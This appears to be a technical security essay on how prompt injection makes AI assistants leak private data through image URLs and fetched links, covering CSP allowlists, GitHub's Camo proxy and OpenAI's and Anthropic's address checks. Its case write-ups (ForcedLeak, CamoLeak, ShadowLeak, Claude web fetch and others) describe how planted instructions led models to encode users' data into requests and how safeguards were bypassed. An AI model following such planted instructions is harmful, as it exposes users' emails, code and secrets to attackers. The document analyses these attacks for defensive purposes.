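The standard is also less strict about redirects, which are replies telling the browser to go to a different address. The browser still checks the server's name at each step, so if `images.example` redirected it to `attacker.example`, it would stop before contacting the attacker. Veditz (2013), writing from Mozilla to a W3C mailing list, explained that every server in the chain has to be on the allowlist. Otherwise, an attacker could escape the policy through any trusted site that redirects visitors wherever they ask.

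After a redirect, however, the browser ignores the folder or file in an allowlist entry. If a developer permits only the `logos` folder on a large shared site, a direct request can load files only from that folder, but a request redirected from another listed server can load anything on the site. W3C accepts this loss of precision because a hostile page could otherwise use its own policy to work out, by trial and error, where another site had redirected the visitor.

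These checks apply only to redirects that the browser follows. If a listed server fetches another address itself, as a Teams service did in EchoLeak and Bing did in SearchLeak, the browser isn't involved in the second request.

The standard has no directive for links that a user clicks. Its two directives about navigation restrict only where a page may submit forms and which sites may embed it. A developer who wants to control links must do it in the renderer or an output filter.

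W3C describes CSP as defence in depth, partly because its main purpose is to limit the damage when an attacker gets code into a page. W3C also warns that policies based on servers and paths are hard to get right for sprawling sites, and that exhaustive lists become "brittle, awkward, and difficult to implement and maintain". The warning is about scripts, but lists of allowed image sources have failed in much the same way.

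### Bard: a domain where anyone could run code

In September 2023 Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. An outsider could then give the model text without the user's consent, by sending an email or sharing a document. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger shows that a shared document could make Bard write an image URL containing the user's chat history.

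Bard's CSP blocked the image when its address pointed to an outside server, but the policy's wildcard entries allowed all servers under `google.com` and `googleusercontent.com`. Google uses those domains for Apps Script, which lets customers write small programs and put them online. Rehberger wrote a program there that recorded the data it received in a Google document. Because the program ran on an allowed domain, the browser sent it the chat history.

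Bard's developers presumably trusted both domains because Google owned them. But others could also decide what ran there, so ownership wasn't a good test of whether to trust them.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023. When he asked about it a month later, Google confirmed that it had been fixed. The CSP had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger inferred that Google now filtered data out of image addresses. If he was right, Google fixed the flaw at a different layer and left the unsafe entries in the CSP. That was probably the quickest option, since removing `google.com` from the policy could have broken images from Google's other services, and closing Apps Script to the public would have broken customers' programs.

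Embrace The Red describes the attack as more complex than those on Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude, because Rehberger first had to get around the policy. Even a loose allowlist takes some effort to bypass, but an attacker can reuse the bypass on the next victim. Knowing that outsiders can run code on a Google domain also helps in attacking any other product that allows that domain.

### Agentforce: a domain that had expired

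Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers and sales prospects. Salesforce's AI agents, called Agentforce, answer employees' questions about those records. A feature called Web-to-Lead creates a new record when someone submits a form on a company's public website, so anyone on the internet can write text that Agentforce will later read.

The security company Noma found that instructions planted in such a form could make Agentforce collect other prospects' details, including email addresses, and put them in an image URL. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak. The employee only had to ask Agentforce about the new record to trigger it.

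Salesforce's CSP was supposed to block images from untrusted servers, but it still allowed a domain that had expired (Willison, 2025). The researchers registered the domain and received the data in their server's log. *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the domain cost about $5 and that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

The allowlist entry was probably safe when someone at Salesforce added it. It became unsafe when the domain's registration lapsed, although nobody had edited the policy. The browser checks a server's domain name but can't detect that the domain has a new owner.

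CSP's reporting feature would not have warned Salesforce either. Browsers can notify a site when they block a request, but this request was allowed, as any leak through a listed server would be.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Salesforce regained control of the domain and corrected its CSP. On 8 September it also began enforcing a new rule on its agents' output.

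### Salesforce's second control

The new rule uses an existing Salesforce feature called Trusted URLs, a list of approved addresses. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Salesforce's software replaces every address that isn't on the list with a redaction notice before Agentforce's chat window displays an answer. This covers images, links and addresses inside HTML or style instructions, so the browser can't load an unlisted address and the user can't click on one.

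Unlike a CSP, Agentforce's allowlist covers links. It is also stricter than Gemini's link filter, which removes only addresses flagged as unsafe, so Agentforce's users lose legitimate links until someone approves them. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI Against Prompt* (2025) told administrators to add any outside feedback forms, knowledge bases and other services that their agents mention.

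The redaction rule and the browser's CSP check aren't independent, because both rely on the administrator's list of trusted URLs. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, which documents an earlier version of the feature, says that each new entry has permission to load images by default. TechNadu adds that an approved URL applies throughout the company's Salesforce system, not just to its agents. One bad entry could therefore let an image through both controls.

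The redaction rule protects more against mistakes in the addresses that Salesforce maintains itself. Salesforce puts some of its own addresses in every customer's CSP without listing them as trusted URLs. If one of those domains expired, the CSP would permit an image from it, but the redaction rule would remove the image first, unless Salesforce had also exempted the domain from redaction.

PromptArmor also points out that redacting URLs doesn't control what an agent does with its tools. Another Salesforce setting limits the damage from a leak by any route by replacing names, email addresses, card numbers and some other sensitive data with placeholders before the text reaches the model. A URL composed by the model would then contain the placeholders, but masking by pattern can miss unusual secrets, just as an output filter that scans for them can.

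### Superhuman: a form that keeps what it receives

Superhuman is an email app with an AI assistant. In a January 2026 note, Willison described how a single hostile email could make the assistant leak other emails when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The attack sent out content from dozens of messages, including financial, legal and medical information.

Superhuman's CSP allowed images from the domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. A form there could save data contained in the address of a web request like the one a browser makes to load an image. The attacker could then read the stolen emails as responses to their own form.

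Bard's developers might have found their mistake by asking whether outsiders could run code on a listed domain. That question wouldn't have been enough for Superhuman, because the attacker ran no code on Google's servers and instead used the normal function of Google Forms, which is to collect answers for the person who made the form.

Superhuman also had less control over the domain it allowed than Google had in the Bard case. It could remove Google's domain from its policy, but it couldn't decide which services Google offered there or learn about new ones in advance. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the report as a high priority and issuing a fix, but he doesn't say what the company changed.

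Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the same domain as its example of an address to approve, because customers who keep files in Google Drive want the agent's answers to include them. Approving the domain for images could repeat Superhuman's mistake, while approving it for links is less risky because the user has to click. The instructions don't include a step for checking the image setting, which matters if Salesforce still turns it on by default.

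PromptArmor recommends turning images off for a trusted address unless the company intends to display images from it. It also advises against wildcards that cover sites where users can publish their own content. Bard's policy included such a wildcard, but Superhuman's problem didn't require one.

### Lists for agents that use the network

An agent that runs programs or operates a browser can send data out without displaying an image. Developers often restrict such agents with a broader allowlist, which the software around the agent enforces instead of the user's browser. These allowlists have failed in the same way.

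Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could by default send web requests only to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, Willison wrote about an attack by PromptArmor in which planted instructions made Cowork upload files to that API using the attacker's credentials. The attacker could then retrieve the files from their own Anthropic account.

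The list checked which company would receive the files but not which customer's account, so the attacker didn't need an expired domain or any code running on Anthropic's domain. Cloud storage and code-hosting services have the same problem, because users and attackers can have accounts on the same server. To keep such a service on the list safely, a company would have to check the account as well, for example by accepting only the user's own credentials.

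Google made a more obvious mistake with its coding tool Antigravity. Antigravity's browser tool could open only sites on an allowlist, but Willison reported in November 2025 that the default list included a public site for logging web requests. Anyone can create an address on that site and read the requests sent to it. PromptArmor showed that a malicious web page could make the agent send a programmer's code and cloud credentials to such an address.

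Programmers use request-logging sites to test software, which may be why Google listed one. At the time, Google said on its page for security researchers that data theft through prompt injection was a known issue it was working to fix. Willison recommended giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, to reduce the damage from a theft.

### When an allowlist is a guarantee

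| Product | Destination on the list | How an outsider could receive data there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bard | All servers under two Google domains | Run a program |
| Agentforce | An expired domain | Register the domain |
| Superhuman | The domain shared by Google Docs and Google Forms | Create a form |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's API | Open an account |
| Antigravity | A public request-logging site | Create a log |

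All five lists blocked requests to servers they didn't include. But a list can guarantee that private data stays inside a company only if nobody outside the company can receive data through any server on the list. This condition has to cover requests that a server forwards as well as data it stores, because otherwise the leaks through Teams and Bing would count as safe.

This is much stronger than trusting the organisation that runs a server. The Superhuman and Cowork attacks could work even if Google and Anthropic were careful and honest, because their servers accepted data from one person and made it available to another, as many useful online services do.

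One unsafe entry breaks the guarantee, so longer lists are riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe. A list of four, like Bing Chat's in 2023, would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one unsafe entry. A list of 29, like the one in the Copilot policy that Aim Labs studied, would have a 44% chance. A wildcard covering thousands of servers should count as more than one entry.

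Anthropic's web fetch tool lets developers restrict Claude to chosen domains. Willison thinks a developer could build on it safely if those domains "absolutely cannot be used for exfiltrating data", but he says such domains are tricky to find.

A server is easiest to verify when it does very little. A company could set up a domain that serves only picture files created by its own software, with no customer uploads, forms, redirects or requests to other servers. The company would also have to keep outsiders from accessing the domain's logs, including through any supplier that delivers the pictures. This would be enough for a chatbot that displays only pictures it has made, but not for an email assistant that has to show pictures from across the web.

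### Who can keep the condition true

The developer who writes a CSP usually can't guarantee this condition alone, because other people can make the policy unsafe without editing it. Someone in another department may forget to renew a listed domain, or a product team may add a form to a server without knowing that the server is on the list.

Salesforce splits the work further, between its own staff and each customer's administrators. An administrator needs two powerful permissions, "Customize Application" and "Modify All Data", to edit the trusted list. This limits who can make a mistake, but it doesn't help an administrator find out whether a service on an outside domain records what it receives.

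A central security team is probably the best team to manage a company's allowlist, but only if it also has a say over the listed servers. It would need the power to stop another team from adding public uploads to a listed server, or to remove the server from the allowlist first. It could also give each entry a named owner and delete entries that nobody renews. A routine check of registration dates should have caught Salesforce's expired domain, but finding the problems at Google and Superhuman required someone who knew what the listed domains could do.

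A page can carry several CSP policies at once, and W3C requires the browser to block a request unless all of them allow it. The security team could therefore set a short list that product developers can narrow but can't extend. Before enforcing the list, the team could run it in report-only mode, in which the browser lets requests through but reports those the policy would have blocked. The reports would show which legitimate pictures the shorter list would break.

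A company can't keep the condition true for servers that belong to someone else. Superhuman's security team could have studied every Google service on the listed domain and still been wrong after Google's next release. A company can leave outside servers off its list and not show their images, or it can fetch the images through a proxy, which needs its own rule for what it may request.

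## Image proxies: email and GitHub Copilot Chat

An image proxy lets a company show images from anywhere on the web while the browser's allowlist lists only the proxy. Email providers used proxies years before chatbots existed, because senders had long been able to use outside images to see who was reading their messages.

### What Gmail's proxy hid

A marketing email often contains an image whose name is unique to the recipient. When the mail program loads the image, the sender learns who opened the message, as Word to the Wise's *Gmail deploys image proxy servers* (2013) explains. Loading the image also reveals the reader's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Gmail and other email services therefore asked users before showing outside images, though they said this was because a sender might use an image to attack the reader's computer, according to The Next Web's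 *Gmail for desktop now automatically shows images in your messages* (2013).

On 12 December 2013, Gmail stopped asking users by default before showing images in emails. Rae-Grant (2013) announced in *Images Now Showing* that Google would fetch all images through its own proxy servers and check them for known viruses. Users could choose to keep the old prompt. Word to the Wise found that Gmail was rewriting image addresses to point to Google, apparently as it delivered each message.

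Senders then learned much less about their readers. According to MarTech's *How Gmail Improved Security & Email Analytics by Caching Images*, every message opened in Gmail's web page or apps seemed to have been opened in Firefox in Mountain View, California, where Google kept its image servers. Senders also didn't receive the reader's cookies, the identifiers that let a website recognise a returning browser, because the proxy didn't have them.

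But the proxy still had to request the address the sender had written. Valsorda tested the proxy and found that marketers could still tell whether anyone had seen their email because it didn't keep copies of the images, although one report had predicted they would lose this ability. Keeping copies would have hidden later openings but not the first, since each recipient's image has a different name. To hide the first opening, Google would have had to fetch every image when the message arrived, even for messages nobody read.

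### EFAIL: decrypted email in an image address

*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, May 2018) showed that an image request could reveal the text of an encrypted email. An attacker who had a copy of an encrypted message but couldn't read it sent it back to the victim in a new form. The victim's mail program decrypted the message, treated the decrypted text as part of an image address and requested the image. That last step was the same as in the chatbot leaks, although no language model was involved.

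The attack had two versions. In one, the attacker altered the encrypted text, which older encryption formats allowed. In the other, the attacker placed the unaltered encrypted text inside a new message, and the mail program wrongly joined the parts.

EFAIL affected two encryption standards, S/MIME and OpenPGP. Most of the argument was about OpenPGP and GnuPG, a free program that many mail programs use to decrypt OpenPGP messages. GnuPG's official statement, *Efail press release* (Hansen, 2018), blamed "buggy email clients". GnuPG had supported a check for tampering since 2000 and printed a warning when a message failed it. A mail program that acted on the warning would not have displayed the message. According to *A unified timeline*, GnuPG's founder, Werner Koch, had told the researchers in November 2017 that Enigmail, a mail plug-in that used GnuPG, was "doing something wrong".

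In *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?* (Cryptography Engineering), the cryptographer Matthew Green called GnuPG "very much at fault" because it released the decrypted text before reporting that the check had failed. He accepted that this design might once have been reasonable, but by 2018 many mail programs were misusing it, and a change in GnuPG would have protected them all. In *E-Mail Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Schneier (2018) called GnuPG's defence "arguably true, but irrelevant" and thought GnuPG should fix the problem anyway.

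The technical details support fixing both sides. Hansen wrote that correct use of the tampering check "completely prevents this attack", but that is true only of the version that altered the encrypted text, because unaltered text passes the check. A mail program could block the image route in both versions by refusing to contact outside servers. *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME* (Koch, 2018) lists this as one of two remedies, along with encryption that has a built-in tampering check. S/MIME programs didn't use such encryption in practice, so Koch saw no quick repair for them except to stop using HTML email.

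Relying on mail programs had its own weakness, because most of them had contacted remote servers far too readily, "even when set up not to", according to Green, quoted by TechTarget. Stricter checking also caused complaints. When Enigmail's Patrick Brunschwig made the plug-in enforce GnuPG's warning, he received five bug reports within 12 hours (Brunschwig, 2018, in the same mailing-list thread as Koch).

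Seven years later, Gillmor, Hoeneisen and Melnikov (2025) wrote official guidance for makers of mail programs on behalf of the internet's main standards body. *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security* forbids mail programs from producing the alterable kind of OpenPGP encryption and requires them to interpret incoming messages defensively. Gillmor and colleagues say that most mail programs with encryption don't yet follow the guidance.

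A proxy like Gmail's would not have stopped this leak if it accepted any address the mail program produced after decryption. It would have forwarded the decrypted text to the attacker, and the proxy's operator would have received a copy too. To block the request, a proxy must be able to check whether someone approved the address before the private text was available.

### How GitHub's proxy decides what to fetch

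GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, lets users put outside images in comments and project descriptions. It built its proxy, Camo, because browsers displayed warnings when a secure page loaded an image over an unencrypted connection. According to GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3*, the company rewrote the image addresses so that the images came through its own servers. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* explains that the company later did this for all outside images to keep readers' browser information from other companies. GitLab, a similar service, recommends a proxy to keep image hosts from logging readers' IP addresses.

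Camo fetches only addresses that GitHub's software has signed. When a user posts an outside image, GitHub's server combines the image's address with a secret key to calculate a code called an HMAC. It then writes a Camo address containing both the code and the original address. When a browser requests that Camo address, the proxy repeats the calculation. If *u* is the original address, *k* the secret key and *t* the code in the request, Camo fetches the image only if

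*t* = HMAC(*k*, *u*)

Nobody without the key can calculate the code for a new address, and changing one character of a signed address makes its code wrong. If a model wrote private data into the original address, Camo would reject the request, so the attacker's server would receive nothing.

GitHub first added signatures for routine administration. They let the company clear stored images, ban images and limit the number of requests, according to a copy of Camo's documentation on GitHub. By 2017 GitHub also relied on them to prevent leaks. It already restricted image sources in its CSP for the same reason (GitHub, 2016), and it hired the security firm Cure53 to look for gaps.

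Cure53 found that two outside services on the list could pass data to an attacker. Google Analytics would record the data in the attacker's own account, much as Google Forms later did with Superhuman's emails. Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, had its own proxy. When Gravatar had no picture for someone, the proxy would fetch a substitute from an address given in the request, which could be on any server. If the address was on the attacker's server, the proxy would deliver the data there, as a Microsoft Teams service later did in EchoLeak.

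GitHub removed both services from its image list and began fetching Gravatar's pictures through Camo. GitHub (2017) reasoned that an attacker could not use a Camo address without knowing the full address in advance. The attacks Cure53 tested made the browser copy text from the page into an image address. The attacker had never seen that text, so they couldn't have obtained a signature for an address containing it.

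### CamoLeak: valid signatures, leaked data

Copilot Chat on GitHub's website could explain a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that it also followed instructions in hidden comments, an official GitHub feature for text that readers of the page don't see. Legit Security explains that Copilot had the same permissions as the person asking the question, so a stranger's hidden comment could direct a model that could read that person's private code.

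GitHub's CSP blocked images from servers that GitHub didn't own, but it allowed images from Camo, which was on a GitHub domain. A rule limiting images to trusted domains, like the 2024 fix in VS Code, would have allowed them too. Only the signature check could keep an image in Copilot's answer from sending a request to an outside server through Camo.

Mayraz got past that check with genuine signatures. GitHub signs the outside images that users post, so he could obtain valid Camo addresses for images on his own server before the attack. Copilot's choice of which images to display encoded the private data, so he could read it from the requests to his server even though the addresses themselves contained none. In demonstrations, he extracted the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private project and searched a user's code for cloud access keys.

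Legit Security gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub fixed it by turning off image rendering in Copilot Chat, a change in place by 14 August 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub told Mayraz that Camo could no longer be used to leak users' sensitive information. The attack became public on 8 October, the date of the coverage listed in OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

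Camo's signature check worked as designed, and GitHub's 2017 reasoning about it was still correct, though incomplete. Mayraz did know every image address in advance. The attacks GitHub described in 2017 made the browser copy text into an image address without interpreting it, whereas in CamoLeak a language model read the secret first and then selected images to match it.

If a proxy accepts *N* addresses, the choice of address in one request reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, and the choices in *m* requests reveal at most *m* log₂ *N*. A company that allowed an answer to show three images from a list of 1,000 would limit the leak to about 30 bits per answer. That is far too little for a document but enough for a six-digit security code. Even a list of one image can leak one bit, because the host can see whether the request arrives. OpenAI's check against an index of public addresses has a comparable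 limit, since a model can choose among public addresses too.

Caching images at the proxy can reduce the leak by hiding repeated requests for the same image. Camo cached images, but Mayraz found a way around this. Splitting a secret across several requests also makes a leak less reliable. When Lan and colleagues split secrets this way, one measure of the attack's success fell by 73%, though filters that inspect each request separately could still miss the leak.

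GitHub stopped Copilot's answers from requesting images automatically, so it no longer mattered which addresses had signatures. It could keep Camo on ordinary project pages, where the author has already chosen the images and the page requests the same ones whatever private code the reader can access. The repair does not stop other attacks that use hidden comments. Mayraz had also used them to make Copilot recommend a malicious software package and write a link that sent out private code if the user clicked it.

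### When a proxy can guarantee that nothing leaks

A proxy can guarantee that image requests don't leak private data only if outside servers receive the same requests whatever that data contains. A signature on an image address shows only that someone's software accepted the address earlier.

A company could meet this condition by downloading and storing every image linked in the outside material before giving the model private data, such as the user's emails or files. When the model included a picture in its answer, the browser would load the stored copy from the company's server. The attacker's server would receive no image requests after the model saw the private data, so those requests couldn't contain any of it.

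The order of events doesn't prevent leaks by itself. The software has to download every image, including ones that no answer will show, because a later selection could depend on the private data. It also can't download an image again from the original server when the user reads the answer, since that request would reveal which image the model chose. And if the assistant reads the user's email before deciding which web pages to open, its choice of pages may already reveal something about the email.

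These rules suit a mail service better than a general assistant. A mail service can download all of a newsletter's images on delivery, which would also stop the sender from learning when someone opened it. But downloading on delivery isn't safe for messages that an assistant writes after reading private files. Willison reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its user an email with outside images that leaked data when the user opened it, and downloading those images on delivery would have leaked the data sooner.

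In a long conversation, the user's private data is often already in the model's context when a new web page arrives, so it is too late to fetch that page's images safely. Stored copies also go out of date. GitHub's *About anonymized image URLs* explains how to make Camo fetch new versions of images that have changed, but a company with the stricter design couldn't offer that option.

A less disruptive change would be to make each signature valid only in one conversation and for a short time. Camo doesn't restrict who can use its signatures, and GitHub's documentation warns that anyone who receives a Camo address may view the image. Tying signatures to a conversation would have stopped Mayraz from preparing usable addresses elsewhere. But if the chat software then signed every image in the material the model read, an attacker could include a set of images there for the model to choose from,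 and the same kind of leak would be possible again.

| How the client handles outside images | Does the host learn the reader's IP address? | Can a newly written address leak data? | Can the choice of images leak data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loads them directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a proxy that fetches any address | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a proxy that fetches only addresses signed in advance | No | No | Yes |
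| Shows stored copies, all fetched before the model sees private data | No | No | No |
| Shows no outside images | No | No | No |

A coding assistant rarely needs outside images, so GitHub could get the protection in the last row with little inconvenience to its users. Storing every image in advance makes more sense for products such as email assistants, whose users expect to see the images in their messages.

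## Checking each address: ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude open web pages from anywhere on the internet, often when the user's private data is already in the model's context. OpenAI and Anthropic can't list every safe server in advance or download every page before the model reads something private. Both companies now check each address instead, and the software opens it automatically only if there is good reason to think the model didn't compose it. OpenAI took nearly three years to publish such a rule, and Anthropic's version had an exception that a researcher exploited in July 2026.

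### ChatGPT's secret check

Rehberger reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI in early April 2023, by email because OpenAI had no bug bounty programme then. OpenAI's initial response was "won't fix", and in 2026 he wrote on Embrace The Red that there had been "little traction or appetite" for a repair. While the leak went unfixed, OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins, web browsing and a code interpreter, and he thought the risk grew with each release.

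In December 2023, Rehberger took details from a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. The next day, Embrace The Red reported that OpenAI had introduced its server check on image addresses, called url_safe, which ChatGPT's web page queried before loading each image.

The rule was secret, and some decisions were puzzling. The service still approved some images from arbitrary domains. It accepted one image on Rehberger's own website and rejected another with an almost identical address. He guessed that OpenAI might be checking addresses against Bing's web index, and hoped that a language model wasn't making the decision alone.

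Willison called the fix "half-baked". He found it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked all images from outside domains, and he expected a creative attacker to find a way to hide data from the check.

Every client also needed its own code to consult url_safe, and the iPhone app did not have it yet. Rehberger suspected OpenAI had put this step in the client to keep answers streaming quickly, but he thought a check on the server would be better because it would protect every client at once. He did see an advantage in sending every address through one service, because OpenAI could watch the requests for signs of an attack and might later let business customers set stricter rules.

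### Approved domains that outsiders could use

The service approved some domains as a whole. In October 2024 Rehberger reported several ways to bypass it to OpenAI, and he presented some of them at the Black Hat Europe security conference that year. He had found two approved domains where he could read the server's logs. One belonged to Microsoft's cloud storage service, where customers can open an account and inspect the requests it receives. Superhuman's allowlist had failed similarly, because it included a domain where anyone could create a form.

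Some of these routes were still open when Rehberger published Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025. The consequences were worse by then because ChatGPT had started placing details of the user's recent conversations in the model's context, so a hostile PDF could expose earlier chats as well as the current one. Rehberger had asked OpenAI about the fix several times over the previous month but got no update. He published the demonstration but withheld the planted instructions.

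Tenable independently found a different weakness and reported it on 10 December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains that url_safe always approved Bing addresses. But links in Bing's search results are Bing addresses that redirect to the sites found, so an approved address could lead to an unapproved site. Unlike a browser enforcing a content security policy, url_safe apparently checked only the address it received, not the site that address redirected to.

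OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report the same day. Tenable then asked for an update six times, the last on 4 March 2025, and wrote in its advisory that the problem remained unresolved.

Rehberger recommended that OpenAI approve fewer domains, publish the list and let companies manage it for their own employees. A public list would have helped attackers too, but two separate research teams had found the bad entries even though the list was secret.

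Around August 2025 OpenAI tightened the check, which blocked the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated. Shortly before that, he had noticed that ChatGPT's page no longer exposed the url_safe requests. Outsiders, who already couldn't see the check's rule, could no longer see its verdicts either.

### Requests from OpenAI's own servers

ChatGPT also makes requests that never pass through the user's browser. Its Deep Research agent runs on OpenAI's servers and gathers material from many sources, which can include the user's Gmail account. In June 2025 the security company Radware found that an email with hidden instructions could make the agent send out data from the mailbox, even if the user never opened the email. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak and described it as the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data.

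A content security policy on ChatGPT's web page could not have stopped ShadowLeak, because OpenAI's server contacted the attacker directly. The employer's network equipment would not have detected a request to the attacker either. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the flaw on 18 June and OpenAI patched it in early August.

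Radware later got past that patch with an attack it called ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a January 2026 news story, reports that OpenAI's restrictions still allowed very small changes to an address. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT could open, with an exception for links in a well-known public index. Whether ChatGPT could open a link then depended less on how the address looked and more on whether it had existed before the conversation.

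A search tool can need the same protection. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported that attackers could use Notion's agent to steal customer data because its web search tool accepted full addresses as well as search terms. Willison suggested that Notion remove this option as a short-term fix. A check on the agent's page-opening tool would have missed the request because the agent would have sent the address through the search tool.

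### The public-index rule, step by step

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained its current rule in a blog post and an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The rule covers both pages that an agent opens and images that it displays. As OpenAI's post describes it, the check works as follows:

1. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
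2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, its software looks for that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the index contains the address, ChatGPT loads the page or image.
4. If it doesn't, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning before anything loads.

Rehberger adds that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT also accepts an address for the rest of a chat once the user has entered it in a message. In 2023 he guessed that ChatGPT used Bing's index, but he now says it uses OpenAI's own.

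The rule works because the crawler has no access to users' private conversations, so the model can't have built an address the crawler recorded from what a user said in one. If the crawler has recorded the page `collect` on OpenAI's placeholder server, `attacker.example`, ChatGPT may load that page automatically. But if a planted instruction makes the model add the user's private information to the end of the address, the new address isn't in the index, so the software holds the request.

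OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. Someone may already have posted a link containing private information on a public page, where a crawler could find it. The protection also depends on keeping the index separate from users' activity. If OpenAI added addresses from conversations to it, an address that the check had blocked could pass the next time.

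### Why the exact address matters

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but decided not to rely on that, because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. A short list would also trigger frequent warnings, because people use many websites that aren't well known.

Redirects are less dangerous under the exact-address rule than when a whole domain is trusted. A public address may still redirect ChatGPT to an unknown server, but that address contains no private data for the redirecting server to pass on. With a trusted domain, the first address can already contain the data.

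At four of the five other products where allowlists failed, the private data was in the address itself, so checking the request's exact address would have stopped the leak even though the domain was on the list.

| Product | Where the data was | Would an exact-address check have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bard | In an image address on a Google domain | Yes |
| Agentforce | In an image address on an expired domain | Yes |
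| Superhuman | In an address that submitted data to a Google form | Yes |
| Antigravity | In an address on a request-logging site | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | In files uploaded to Anthropic's API | No |

Claude Cowork is the exception because its agent sent the files in the body of the request. The address was the one all Anthropic customers use for uploads, so it contained nothing private. OpenAI's guarantee doesn't cover such leaks, so a product that lets an agent upload files or submit forms needs another control for those actions.

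The rule also blocks harmless requests. A crawler may not have reached a page published an hour ago, and it can't record pages that require a login. Many sites generate an address for each query, such as a search for trains between two stations on a particular date, and the crawler is unlikely to have visited every combination. OpenAI criticises trusted-site lists for causing false alarms, but its post gives no figures for how often its own check causes them.

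Even so, users can judge the check better than they could in 2023. They can't inspect the index, but they know the rule and can work out what should happen when a model adds private text to an address. Rehberger welcomed the openness and called the new check a significant improvement. His earlier request for a list of approved domains matters less under this rule, because an address no longer passes just by being on a reputable domain.

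### What the check leaves open

According to Rehberger, a model's choice among known addresses can still reveal some information to whoever runs the servers. He says OpenAI's paper acknowledges this limit, which he had also described.

Rehberger proposes two ways to reduce this. OpenAI could keep a copy of each response, perhaps for only a few minutes, and reuse it if the agent requests the same address again. Or it could stop the agent from visiting an address more than once in a session. Either change would keep repeat requests from reaching the outside server, though the copy would work only until it expired. He had not recently tested whether OpenAI already used these measures.

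Keeping a copy seems the more practical option. An agent may need to return to a page to check a detail, and with a copy it could do so without contacting the site again. The copy may be out of date, which matters for a stock price but not for most articles. In 2023 Rehberger had also suggested limiting each answer to one image or a handful, which, unlike either of his later proposals, would restrict the number of different addresses requested. None of these measures would prevent the first request, so a leak would be smaller and harder to carry out but still possible.

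Willison took the arrival of Lockdown Mode, a stricter optional setting, as a sign that ChatGPT's default protection was not robust against a determined attacker. OpenAI does not present the check as a complete defence either. It still trains its models to resist prompt injection, monitors for attempts to get around the rule and has people attack its systems to find weaknesses. In its post, OpenAI calls this an ongoing engineering problem and invites outside researchers to report what they find.

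### Claude's web fetch tool

Anthropic's web fetch tool, which Claude uses to open pages, checks each address against the conversation instead of a crawler's index. It opens an address only if the address has already appeared in an approved place, such as the user's message or web search results. The tool won't open an address that Claude has just written from the user's private data, because that address hasn't appeared in any such place.

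When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, the company recommended using it only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). A later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, said that Claude could not construct addresses itself but that some "residual risk" remained. It advised worried developers to turn off the tool, limit the number of requests or allow only domains known to be safe.

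Claude, Anthropic's own chat product, had the combination this warning described. It remembered details from users' past conversations and could open web pages written by strangers. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could still use such pages to extract private information. *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the case, dates his report to 9 July.

Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the tool also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched. An attacker's site could therefore supply the addresses, and Claude's choices among them revealed information about the user. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The ban on composing addresses had no effect because Claude had not composed any of them.

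Willison had been impressed by the tool's design before Paul found the hole. The exception was in the developer documentation, which listed earlier fetch results as an approved source of addresses. It probably looked harmless because browsing normally involves following links. But it let whoever wrote an untrusted page choose, in response to Claude's earlier requests, which addresses the tool would accept.

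Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, so it did not pay Paul a bounty. It fixed Claude's chat product by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. An attacker may still get a page into search results, but can't keep adding approved links as Claude reads the site. The drawback is that Claude can't open a source linked in a fetched article unless the user supplies the address or the search tool finds it.

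### Different rules in Anthropic's developer products

After the July correction to Claude's chat, the API version of the tool still accepted links from earlier fetched pages by default, according to a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's developer documentation. Developers can now turn off individual sources with a setting called `url_sources`. A company could use it to exclude fetched pages but keep search results, which would bring the tool closer to the corrected rule in Claude's chat.

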